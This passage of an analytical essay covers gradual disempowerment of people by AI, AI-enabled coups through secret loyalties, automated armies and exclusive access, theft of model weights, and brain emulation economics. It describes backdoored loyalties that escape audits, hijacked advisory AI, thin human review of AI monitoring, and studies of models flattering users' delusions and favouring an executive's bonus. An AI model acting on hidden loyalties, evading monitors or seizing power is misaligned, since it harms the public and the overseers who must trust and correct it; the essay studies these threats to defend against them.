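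So rulers who don't need people's taxes may still look after people they fear. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a state with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and suppress uprisings with drones. That is plausible, but no oil state has tested it, since they all still need people to keep order.

Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, rejects another version of the curse, in which growing oil and gas production crowds out manufacturing. He finds no support for it in the past experience of the United States, Australia, Chile or Norway. His finding is a good reason not to treat the curse as a law of economics, but it does not address whether governments neglect citizens they don't need to tax.

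### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a competition among ideas, habits and beliefs, in which the ones that spread best survive. Recipes, crafts and ways of settling quarrels spread partly because they help the people who adopt them. Harmful ideas spread too, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others.

AI could weaken this check by creating ideas, passing them on and choosing among them. If AI systems kept an ideology alive, it could spread without healthy human followers. AI could also test new forms of propaganda or addictive entertainment much faster than people learn to resist them. Many users would welcome some of these changes, since AI companions offer more patience and affection than most people can get from one another.

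An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1. Sydney did little harm. It spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

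A culture can lose relative influence without appearing to decline. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in.

Davidson replies that people would still have the money and would still choose what to watch, read and believe. Those whom AI exploited would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were flourishing. This seems right about harms that show up quickly but is less reassuring about slow ones, because by the time those are visible, there may be no unaffected group left for comparison.

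### How each loss weakens the other defences

People usually expect these systems to correct one another. A government can tax companies that lay off workers, and an angry public can vote out the government. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why this might fail.

One system's influence over another can help or harm people. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. AI companies that grew rich by replacing workers could pay for campaigns against the taxes and rules that would protect those workers.

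A remedy for one loss of power can also create a risk of another. Suppose most people lose their wages and the state pays them an income from taxes on AI. This solves the economic problem, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it, and a government that wanted to silence its critics could threaten to cut off their income. Giving the state power to protect culture from AI would let it decide what people may say. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make the state more vulnerable if AI had already distorted what voters believe.

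Finally, the same incentives operate everywhere at once. Companies want cheaper labour, states want to keep up with their rivals, and lonely people want companions. All three systems can therefore come to depend less on people without anyone coordinating these choices.

Remedies are hard to sustain for the same reason. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems can own. But each measure reduces the benefits of AI, and the larger the reduction, the more companies gain by evading the measure. If only some countries adopt such measures, the countries with the strongest economies could end up being those whose people have the least power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of power.

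### Are workers already losing ground?

The simplest available measure is labour's share, the percentage of output that workers receive as pay and benefits. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that it was 53.0% in US nonfarm businesses in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a lower figure for the previous quarter. The Bureau has presumably revised that figure upward since, so changes of a few tenths of a point mean little.

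Workers' share of all US income, a broader measure, has also fallen. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which that share is less than half.

Labour's share of income can fall while pay rises. If pay per hour goes up by 5% and output per hour by 10%, a share of 55% becomes 55 × 1.05 ÷ 1.10, or 52.5%. Workers are better off but receive a smaller share of what the economy produces, which is a small relative loss.

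AI cannot have caused most of the fall in US workers' share of national income. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the fall came before companies could replace workers with chatbots. *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (Daily Sabah, 2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, with automation and possibly AI contributing more recently.

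The effect of AI on employment is just as hard to isolate. *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?* (McGeever, 2026) notes that Amazon and other large companies are dismissing tens of thousands of workers while spending heavily on AI, but that nobody knows how many of the dismissals AI caused. *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (UA.News, 2026) reports that US employers created 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024. Immigration policy complicates the comparison because, by one estimate, the number of foreign-born workers has dropped by at least 1.1 million since January 2025. The Tribune reports that layoffs across the economy were little changed in September 2026, at 1.6 million.

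UA.News also reports that Goldman Sachs analysts think AI could automate work that takes up 25% of all working hours and displace 6% to 7% of jobs while companies adopt it, though it would also create new jobs. This would be painful for millions of people, but the economy would still need most of its workers.

American workers could vote throughout the long decline, and their share still fell by about 13 percentage points over 65 years. The measure leaves out taxes and benefits, so it overstates the loss to any household that received more help from the government. Even so, the decline suggests that voters may tolerate a slow relative loss for a very long time.

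### Are people already giving up their own judgement?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a more personal kind of loss in conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they did the research. Their colleagues included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers count people as disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a sailor who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation is no less empowered.

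The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so most of the ratings concern the potential for disempowerment, for example when Claude confirms a delusion or a user asks it to make one personal decision after another.

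| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
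| The same, in conversations about health | About 5% |
| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

In the worrying cases, Claude more often agreed too eagerly with what users already believed than invented falsehoods, which it rarely did. These beliefs included that they were prophets or that the intelligence services were following them. Some users sent Claude-written messages to romantic partners or relatives and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

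These rates are low, and the more serious cases are concentrated in a small part of what people use Claude for. The rates may also be underestimates, because a user who regrets taking Claude's advice may never come back to say so. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, but a change in who leaves feedback could explain it.

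Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This may be the most important result for Kulveit's argument, because developers who train models on users' approval could be rewarding models for such conversations.

Sharma and colleagues say much less about economic or political power. They suggest one link to such power, which is that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflected their human members' values, but they did not test this.

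### Would ownership, votes or good advice be enough?

Many critics accept that wages could collapse but doubt that humanity as a whole would lose power. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and those owners are people. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from cheap copies might push their pay down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Wiblin similarly objected in an interview with Duvenaud that people who own all the AI would also receive the profits.

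In the invented economy, the missing 850 units of output would belong to somebody. A 50% tax on them would raise 425. If the government shared that among the people, their income would be 575, and they could buy about 144 units of land and energy even at four times the old price.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that ownership may not bring control. AI might work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise, and some AI systems might effectively own themselves. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that wealth is a poor defence when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

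But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example does not show how humans as a whole would lose their wealth. Davidson also sees no competitive pressure for AI to own property, because an owner can let an AI system make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the proceeds. Like Christiano's point about shareholders, this holds only if the AI is aligned, and it does little for people who own almost nothing. Davidson agrees that economic power could become highly concentrated.

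Those people would have to rely on their votes. States already look after many citizens whose labour they do not need, which gives some reason for hope. Retired people do little paid work, but they vote, and governments pay them pensions. The comparison is imperfect, since workers who expect to retire also support those pensions. If almost nobody worked, voters would have to keep their influence over a state that had no economic use for them. Norway's experience suggests that they would have a better chance if they secured their share of the income while their institutions were still strong.

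The third defence is advice. If everyone had an AI system that faithfully served their interests, it could warn them that they were losing power and help them resist. Kulveit argues in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that such representatives would help but not be enough, because companies and states would have more powerful ones.

Someone who sues a large company already faces better lawyers, but both sides still think with human brains, so a clever person can sometimes outwit the company. If the company can buy far more computing power for its AI, a person with a cheap model would probably lose. Companies' AI systems could also share information and pursue a single strategy, while those of millions of individuals would have different aims and might struggle to act together. Kulveit concludes that people would also need a state whose purpose was to empower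 its citizens. One reader proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful representative and have all the representatives debate under fixed rules, like a parliament.

Another of the paper's authors is unsure that representatives would fail, and thinks it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent together. Better negotiators might end an arms race or find cleverer ways to threaten one another. Nobody has good evidence on this yet. Kulveit's group tried to study how AI systems of unequal ability bargain, but had to scale the work down to almost nothing for lack of money.

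Davidson is more optimistic about cooperation among the people at the top. A few dozen people would control the leading states and AI companies, and honest AI could warn them, as Shulman also argued. These people would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. Davidson also expects a gradual problem to become easier to understand as it develops, and thinks people could leave much of the work until it does.

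He does describe one way this could go wrong. About 20 companies sell AI that is slightly misaligned but does not seek power. Customers come to prefer systems that play down the danger, and they treat warnings as attacks on their way of life. People who want truthful AI can still buy it, but they disapprove of the industry and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. The thumbs-up ratings in the Claude study make the first step more plausible, because they show that people can prefer an AI that serves them badly.

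Davidson thinks this story is possible but is not convinced. He guesses that, if AI is aligned, humanity as a whole is about a tenth as likely to lose its power as a few people are to take nearly all of it, or as misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. If he is right, Kulveit's mechanisms would still matter, but mainly because they could leave most people unable to resist the few who kept their power.

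## How could a small group, a rival or an intruder take power from everyone else?

People could lose their power even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, because the operator might be a president, a general or a company boss who wanted to rule without anyone's consent. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power by using AI in place of human supporters. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, that advanced AI would make it much easier to seize power, even in established democracies.

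Their argument is mostly about AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and about robots that could fully replace soldiers. It doesn't depend on a single company leading the field. Davidson tentatively ranks the danger second only to an AI takeover.

### Why rulers need other people

A dictator needs soldiers and officials to collect taxes, guard buildings and arrest opponents, and they can refuse. In the podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson explains how much a coup depends on them, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. The book argues that a military coup succeeds once soldiers expect it to. Few soldiers want to fight their colleagues, so most want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have won, or they gather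 the top commanders, declare that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, each commander has reason to think the others support it.

A small part of an army can take power even if the rest prefer the old government. Suppose a tenth of the soldiers storm the main government buildings. If none of the others knows what the rest think, they may all stand aside. But the new rulers still need the country to function. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which the military eventually gave up power because so much of society was unhappy with how it governed.

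An executive coup is slower. An elected leader fills the courts and legislature with loyalists and removes limits on executive power one by one. Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades, became authoritarian this way. Such a democracy may not end on any particular day. The leader needs many supporters for years and has to give them reasons they can accept.

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies have rarely had military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too. Davidson considers these countries less secure against executive coups than military ones.

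### Replacing the people who could refuse

Forethought describes three developments that could weaken this protection: AI that is openly loyal to whoever holds office, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Open loyalty could come about without a plot. Suppose a government fears a war and hurries to buy robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that a commander-in-chief must be able to command them. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the leader's orders, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. Years later, the leader gives an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused, and the robots carry it out. Davidson thinks such an army would violate the spirit of the US constitution, but he isn't confident the text would forbid it.

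An AI system with a secret loyalty seems to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests, as a human spy does. Copies of one compromised model could make up an entire workforce. Forethought is most worried about executives at AI companies who have replaced their researchers with obedient AI. Such an executive could order the AI to build a secret loyalty into the next generation, which could pass it on until systems with the same loyalty were working in government offices and the army.

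Exclusive access means a few people can use capabilities nobody else has. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI did all the research, most employees would no longer need access to the best models, and only senior leaders might have it. Forethought calculates that a company could run millions or billions of AI workers by 2030, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain by then. A leader could have these workers plan a political campaign, search for weaknesses in military computers or design weapons.

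A president could openly demand loyal AI and claim a legal right to it, but would have to intervene heavily in an AI company to gain exclusive access. An executive at the company would already have that access but would have to keep the AI's loyalty secret. Davidson points out that somebody might expose the plot five years later by testing a stored copy of the model with a new method. An army would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and its own experts would check them for sabotage. The executive might not know until quite late whether the plan could work.

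### Three routes to power

The most direct way to take power is to control an automated army. Plotters could do this openly through its chain of command, through a hidden loyalty, or by hacking it. They might not need most of the machines. If 10% obeyed them and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the result could be the same as when most human soldiers stand aside.

Plotters could also use AI to mislead a human army. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers take strategic advice from the same AI system. A few senior officers hack it and use it to tell all the others that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This serves the same purpose as capturing a radio station, except that the officers hear the news from a system they already trust for advice.

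A group could also build a private force. This has been slow because it takes many people, any of whom might report it. Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. Such companies depend on soldiers to operate the weapons, and several rival suppliers would have to take part. A company with robot workers and a near monopoly on advanced AI might avoid both problems. In Forethought's scenario, such a company builds a vast industrial base, and when the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots manufacture an army of tiny drones. This route depends more than the others on very fast progress in the physical world, where factories and mines take years to build, so it is probably the least likely to become available early.

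An elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks on the government. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent for minor offences while ignoring the same offences by supporters. AI could also find loopholes in the constitution and write persuasive messages for each group of voters. If officials at the electoral commission objected, the leader could replace them with software. This is the most plausible of the three routes with something like current technology, because it needs no robots and follows an existing pattern.

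### Whom do current systems serve?

An experiment on business advice gives some evidence about open loyalty. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, gave eight AI models information about a fictional company whose chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some runs the company had already reached the target, and in others it was $30,000 short. The models recommended how much to spend on an investment, such as a $75,000 research programme. Cutting the investment could secure the bonus but reduce future revenue. The instructions told every model to be objective and differed only in whom the model reported to.

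| The AI reported to | Rise in the average recommended cut when the bonus was at risk |
|---|---|
| The chief executive | 8.1% of the budget |
| The board of directors | 3.5% |
| An outside audit firm | 4.3% |

The gap between the chief executive's AI and the auditors' is not statistically significant by the usual standard. A follow-up gives clearer evidence. Every model in it reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to a colleague. The recommended cut rose by 12.2% of the budget when the chief executive would get the bonus and by 4.2% when the colleague would.

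The effects are small, and most of the models were already old when So and Imas tested them in April 2026. Three of the eight did not lean towards the chief executive's bonus. Helping a boss earn a bonus is also very different from helping one seize power. But nobody had asked the models to be loyal, so an institution's AI might favour its leader even if the leader never asks it to.

The evidence on secret loyalties is more direct but still limited. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a workshop paper, reports that people can already train such loyalties into models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are public. These loyalties can escape audits that look only at the model's answers. The paper also mentions a widely available model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This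 doesn't by itself show that anybody intended the model to favour that person's opinions.

Researchers disagree about who is most likely to tamper with a model. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on such attacks, considers states the most likely culprits, although they risk retaliation if caught. Forethought considers company leaders the greatest danger. The two differ partly because *AI Integrity* also covers simpler attacks, such as making a model less reliable, for which a state would not need an executive's help. The report agrees that executives could face unprecedented temptation during a sudden jump in capabilities.

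Fewer people inside AI companies are now in a position to notice tampering. Apollo Research's *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity at Anthropic each week, and people read about 50 of them. People still set the overall direction of research and decide whether to release a model.

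Pistillo and colleagues are mainly worried about misaligned AI, but limited human review would also help a dishonest executive, who would have fewer colleagues to deceive. Automated monitors could partly make up for this if they also checked the executive's instructions and sent warnings to someone the executive couldn't fire.

### Rules, audits and several pairs of hands

Forethought proposes that developers train AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone build secret loyalties into AI systems or get around a company's security. It also proposes that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies use AI from several independent developers. More speculatively, governments could ban the use of autonomous weapons against their own citizens and give people an off switch that the AI can't override.

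Other measures would make the rules harder to evade. Independent auditors would examine a model's internal workings and training data. Several people would review all the code used to make it, and different teams would control different stages of its development. Developers would record a digital fingerprint of each finished model, so anyone could later check whether someone had altered it. Companies would tell legislators from all the major parties what their most capable systems can do.

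A secret loyalty has to benefit someone in particular, so auditors can test how a model treats the people most likely to have arranged it. People who look for misalignment in general don't have this advantage. Models from rival companies could also check one another's work, since the same person is unlikely to have compromised all of them. This check would fail if one company were so far ahead that other companies' models couldn't interpret what its systems were doing.

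The rule that AI systems must obey the law is weakest against an executive coup. A leader who has already filled the courts with allies may be able to make each step legal, and in a constitutional crisis two authorities may contradict each other about what the law requires. An AI system would then have to choose between them, and many people would be reluctant to let it.

A powerful leader could also remove the safeguards. Forethought replies that the leader would need another party's consent to remove some of them, such as the terms on which a company sells AI to the government, and that many leaders might be opportunists who would seize power only if it were easy. It also argues that even powerful people should want protection because none of them knows who will be in a position to stage a coup. That last argument seems weaker than the others, because a sitting president or the head of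 the leading AI company already has a fairly good idea who will be. It would therefore be better to win their agreement to the safeguards before anyone is far ahead.

### Would the AI hand over the power?

A would-be ruler would have to give AI enough power to defeat everyone else. People to supervise the AI would be hard to find, because most would oppose the plan. If the AI were misaligned, it could keep the power for itself. This suggests that a sensible leader might never try to take power this way.

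Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put a version of this objection to Davidson. He argued that a company that has trained an AI to hide one loyalty should wonder whether the AI is hiding another from the company. Filan thought that even a 5% chance of a second hidden loyalty might deter the head of an AI company, who presumably already has a comfortable life.

Davidson was not convinced. A company could teach its AI to pass the tests that outsiders use while keeping better tests for itself. He also expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI can hide goals of its own, because people could put a huge research effort into the loyalty, while a scheming AI would have to work out alone how to pass every test. A company that has already decided to release a model has also accepted some risk that the model is misaligned. But he agreed that a coup would probably require spreading the AI through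 the army faster than the company otherwise would, and that fear of misalignment would discourage this.

How much it would discourage them depends on what they have to lose. Let R be the value to a leader of ruling, L the value of the leader's present prospects, and q the chance that the AI keeps the power. If an AI takeover is worth nothing to the leader, the gamble pays when

(1 − q) × R > L

With R = 100 and L = 90, a leader would accept any risk below 10%, so Filan's 5% would not stop the coup. A more contented leader with L = 97 would accept only a risk below 3%, while one who expected to go to prison, with L = 5, would accept any risk below 95%. The objection therefore seems to apply much more to comfortable executives than to a president who is about to lose office and face trial. The formula leaves out conscience and the chance that other people defeat the coup.

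A leader could also be wrong about q. A president who mistakenly trusted an automated army could use it to overthrow the constitution, then lose power to the army itself. By then, the coup would have removed the institutions that might have resisted the AI. So the objection makes a coup somewhat less likely, but it also means that a successful one could lead to an AI takeover. Audits, activity logs and strong security would help against both.

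It is unclear whether a takeover by people or by AI would be worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that people often benefit from immoral behaviour as they grow up, while developers can choose an AI's training data and monitor its actions. But any person or AI that decides to take over is probably less moral than average, and an AI takeover would suggest that alignment had failed badly. Alignment might have failed only partly, though, if the AI had learned good values but had not learned to avoid seizing power to pursue them.

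### A rival that pulls ahead

Outsiders could also take power from a country's people without overthrowing its government. A rival state or company might develop much better AI, and a large enough lead could give it what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage.

Forethought gives several reasons why a lead in AI might last. Training the best models is becoming so expensive that few organisations can afford it, and a government might merge the remaining projects into one. AI that does research could also help the leader move faster than everyone else. The leader could then buy up chips, lobby for rules that hold back competitors, or sabotage their work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies expect an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

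Companies have a commercial reason to tell investors that an early lead will last, and the record so far is mixed. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led on one difficult science test. That is a small group, but the lead kept changing hands within it, which suggests that leads were not yet durable.

If the leading country kept its lead, a coup there would affect people far beyond its borders. Forethought warns that whoever seized power might eventually control the rest of the world. Foreigners would have had no vote in that country before the coup and no way to oppose it. They could be in much the same position even if the country remained a democracy, because its government would answer only to its own citizens. Having several countries with strong AI would offer some protection, provided they did not all depend on the same supplier.

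### What a thief gets

A rival that could not catch up through research might steal a model by copying its weights. The owner would still have the model, but would no longer be the only one who has it.

Suppose a company has enough chips to run a million copies of its best model, and a foreign government with enough chips for 50,000 steals the weights. Both now have equally good AI, but the company can run 20 times as many copies. Six months later, the company has a better model, and the government is behind again unless it has stolen that one too. Stealing the company's research methods could be more useful in the long run, because the government could then build its own successors.

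Stealing the model could make a coup at the company harder, since its leaders would no longer be the only people who have it. But the thief might be a dictator, and could retrain the copy to ignore the developer's rules. If an intruder secretly altered the original instead, the owner would be wrong to trust it but might still install it in ministries and military bases.

The known thefts mostly involve methods and messages. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a hacker copied details of OpenAI's designs from an internal discussion forum in early 2023 but did not reach the systems where the company builds its AI. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the FBI. ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google* describes charges that a Google engineer uploaded more than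 500 confidential files over about a year while secretly working for two Chinese start-ups. The files included details of the data centres where Google trained its models.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The case became public in October. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept conversations, and that the company said it had evidence of plans to place more devices. OpenAI reported the device to the FBI and fired the engineer. The complaint does not explain what the recordings were for, so it is not known whether a rival or a foreign state was involved. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer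 data.

The other case was a limited intrusion at Anthropic by Cathedral, a security start-up. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's human researchers tried for several days to get in and failed, then set AI agents to work. In less than 12 hours, the agents found a way in through third-party business software that Anthropic uses. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not accessed model weights or source code, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity, and that it had cut off access the same day.

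Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to slant their accounts. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) points out that Cathedral sells AI security to the US government and to companies, so a frightening report is good advertising. Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security expert who reviewed the findings for *The Washington Post*, thought that Cathedral had found something important and that Anthropic could have done much better.

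Infobae also describes how three researchers from another start-up, Hacktron AI, reached OpenAI's internal code in July 2026 in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI. It concludes that AI companies guard their models closely but run their offices with the same tools as ordinary businesses. That is consistent with these cases, none of which is known to have involved the loss of a model's weights. But there is little public sign that the intruders seriously tried to take the weights, so the cases do not show that the weights are secure. A state would have more money and patience than a start-up, and it would not tell the victim if it succeeded.

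The cases also suggest that methods are easier to steal than models. A transcript of a research meeting might save a rival months of failed experiments, and investigators cannot rule out such a theft just by finding the model's weights untouched.

### Guarding AI without handing it to a few

Letting fewer people near the most capable systems can help prevent theft, but exclusive access for a few people is one of the conditions for a coup. A government might also want to merge all the leading projects into one secure facility, which could slow the race between companies, leave more time for safety work and make it harder for foreign spies to steal the weights. The merger would also give the few people in control of the facility that exclusive access.

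Some invented numbers can illustrate how the two risks might change. Suppose that each year, every organisation with a dangerous system has a 2% chance of losing a copy to a thief and a 5% chance of attempting a coup. If one attempts a coup, each of the others has a 30% chance of failing to resist, and the coup succeeds only if they all fail.

| Organisations with the system | Chance of at least one theft | Approximate chance of a successful coup |
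|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 3% |
| 3 | 6% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.2% |

As the number of organisations grows, the risk of theft rises steadily, while the risk of a coup soon becomes very small. A handful of organisations could therefore provide most of the protection against a coup, with little reason to add a hundred more. The right number also depends on how much worse a coup would be than a theft, which the table doesn't include.

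The result depends heavily on the organisations being independent. Suppose all five rely on the same developer's software, or one president appoints all their directors, so that if one fails to resist, they all fail. The chance of a successful coup is then about 5 × 5% × 0.3, or 7.5%, which is higher than with a single organisation. An oversight board full of the leader's allies would add people who could leak the system but would be unlikely to resist a coup.

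Forethought recommends against a single national project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Nobody outside such a project would know enough to audit it, and its own audits might rely on AI with the same secret loyalty. If a country does create one, Forethought wants legislators, courts and ideally allied governments to oversee it, and wants several companies to sell access to its models.

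It also argues that who gets access to AI should depend on the capability. Several government bodies should oversee AI that can design weapons, but few people should be able to use it. People who protect critical computer systems should get AI that is good at hacking before anyone else does. A company's employees and outside auditors should have access to its best research AI so they can look for secret loyalties. Most people should be able to use AI that gives strategic advice, because it is useful to them and dangerous mainly when only one side has it.

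People can oversee a system without being able to copy it, so security and shared control conflict less than they first appear to. Legislators could see what a model can do and who is using it while the weights stay in one guarded place. Staff could use the model through a service that records every request. Requiring two people from separate teams to approve any change to the weights would hinder a spy or a dishonest chief executive, but it would do little against a leader who could replace both approvers.

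## What if the improvable systems are copies of human minds?

The systems that replace human workers might be emulations, which are software copies of particular people's brains. Flint took the idea from Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016). Hanson, an economist, imagines companies that scan a worker's brain, run the copy on a fast computer, train it for a job and then copy it a million times. Once emulations are cheap, he expects them to displace people from most jobs and the world economy to double perhaps every few weeks.

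Engineers could improve an emulated judge by trial and error, which they cannot do with a human judge. Whoever directed the emulations would gain much power at first. But emulations would want things for themselves, and they could soon outnumber everyone else.

### What it takes to build one

A language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of imitation a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, the model would probably make one up. An emulation has to reproduce the brain processes that cause the behaviour, so it would recall the real memory or say it had none.

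To copy a mind, researchers would first have to scan the brain. They record the activity of its neurons while the animal is alive, then preserve the dead brain, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, image them, and trace the wiring through the images. Next, they model how each neuron responds to the signals it receives. Finally, they need a computer that can run the model and a real or virtual body to connect it to.

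Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly. This is the largest brain map so far, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The other figures in this table come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Wiring that researchers have mapped in full detail |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | The whole nervous system, in about ten animals |
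| Fruit fly | The whole brain and nerve cord, with 166,691 neurons |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain, only partly checked |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, or less than a millionth of the brain, with 104 neurons fully checked |

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first roundworm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion or so neurons in a human brain would still cost about $8.6 trillion.

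A wiring map is also not enough to build a working model. Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that the map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. One well-known model of the fly brain gave every neuron the same properties and fitted a single number by trial and error, yet it still predicted which neurons take part in feeding. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly that walks, grooms and drinks, and presented the result as an emulation. But the original model left out most of the brain's chemical signalling. Mineault, writing in September about a wave of similar demonstrations, says clearly that nobody has uploaded a fly.

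Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle than the lack of data. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that a Japanese supercomputer has run a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, though the model isn't a copy of any particular mouse's brain.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written by a co-author of the 2025 report, estimates that new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, compared with a 2023 estimate of up to 17 years and billions of dollars. He expects a human emulation within the next few decades. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the goal, so more money could make a large difference.

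Hanson's scenario assumes that emulations arrive before AI can do most human work. That was a reasonable guess when he first described it in 1994, but it now looks unlikely because AI systems complete day-long software projects and nobody has emulated a fly. If AI can do most human work first, it will already have pushed wages down, and employers will have less reason to want emulations. Employers might still want them if AI research made brain scanning much faster, or if they trusted human minds more than AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* examines the hope that emulations could supply trusted human thinking at a critical time.

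### Copying until the wage falls

Suppose, for illustration, that a person needs $20,000 a year to live and an emulation costs $500 a year to run. If contract lawyers earn $60,000 a year, an investor can lend an emulated lawyer the money to copy itself, and the copy can repay the loan from the $59,500 it earns above its running costs. Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage, but copying remains profitable as long as the wage is above $500. Competition therefore pushes the wage towards $500, far below the $20,000 a person needs.

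Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, pointed out that a few willing emulations could fill the market even if most refused to copy themselves. A large share of all contract lawyers, for example, might be copies of one person. Copies would need no childhood or schooling, so their numbers could grow as fast as investors lent the money and factories built the computers to run them.

Training costs would keep some wages higher. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it took to get two emulations to compete for the work.

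| Copies that share the training | Yearly cost of each copy |
|---|---|
| 5 | $20,500 |
| 100 | $1,500 |
| 100,000 | $501 |

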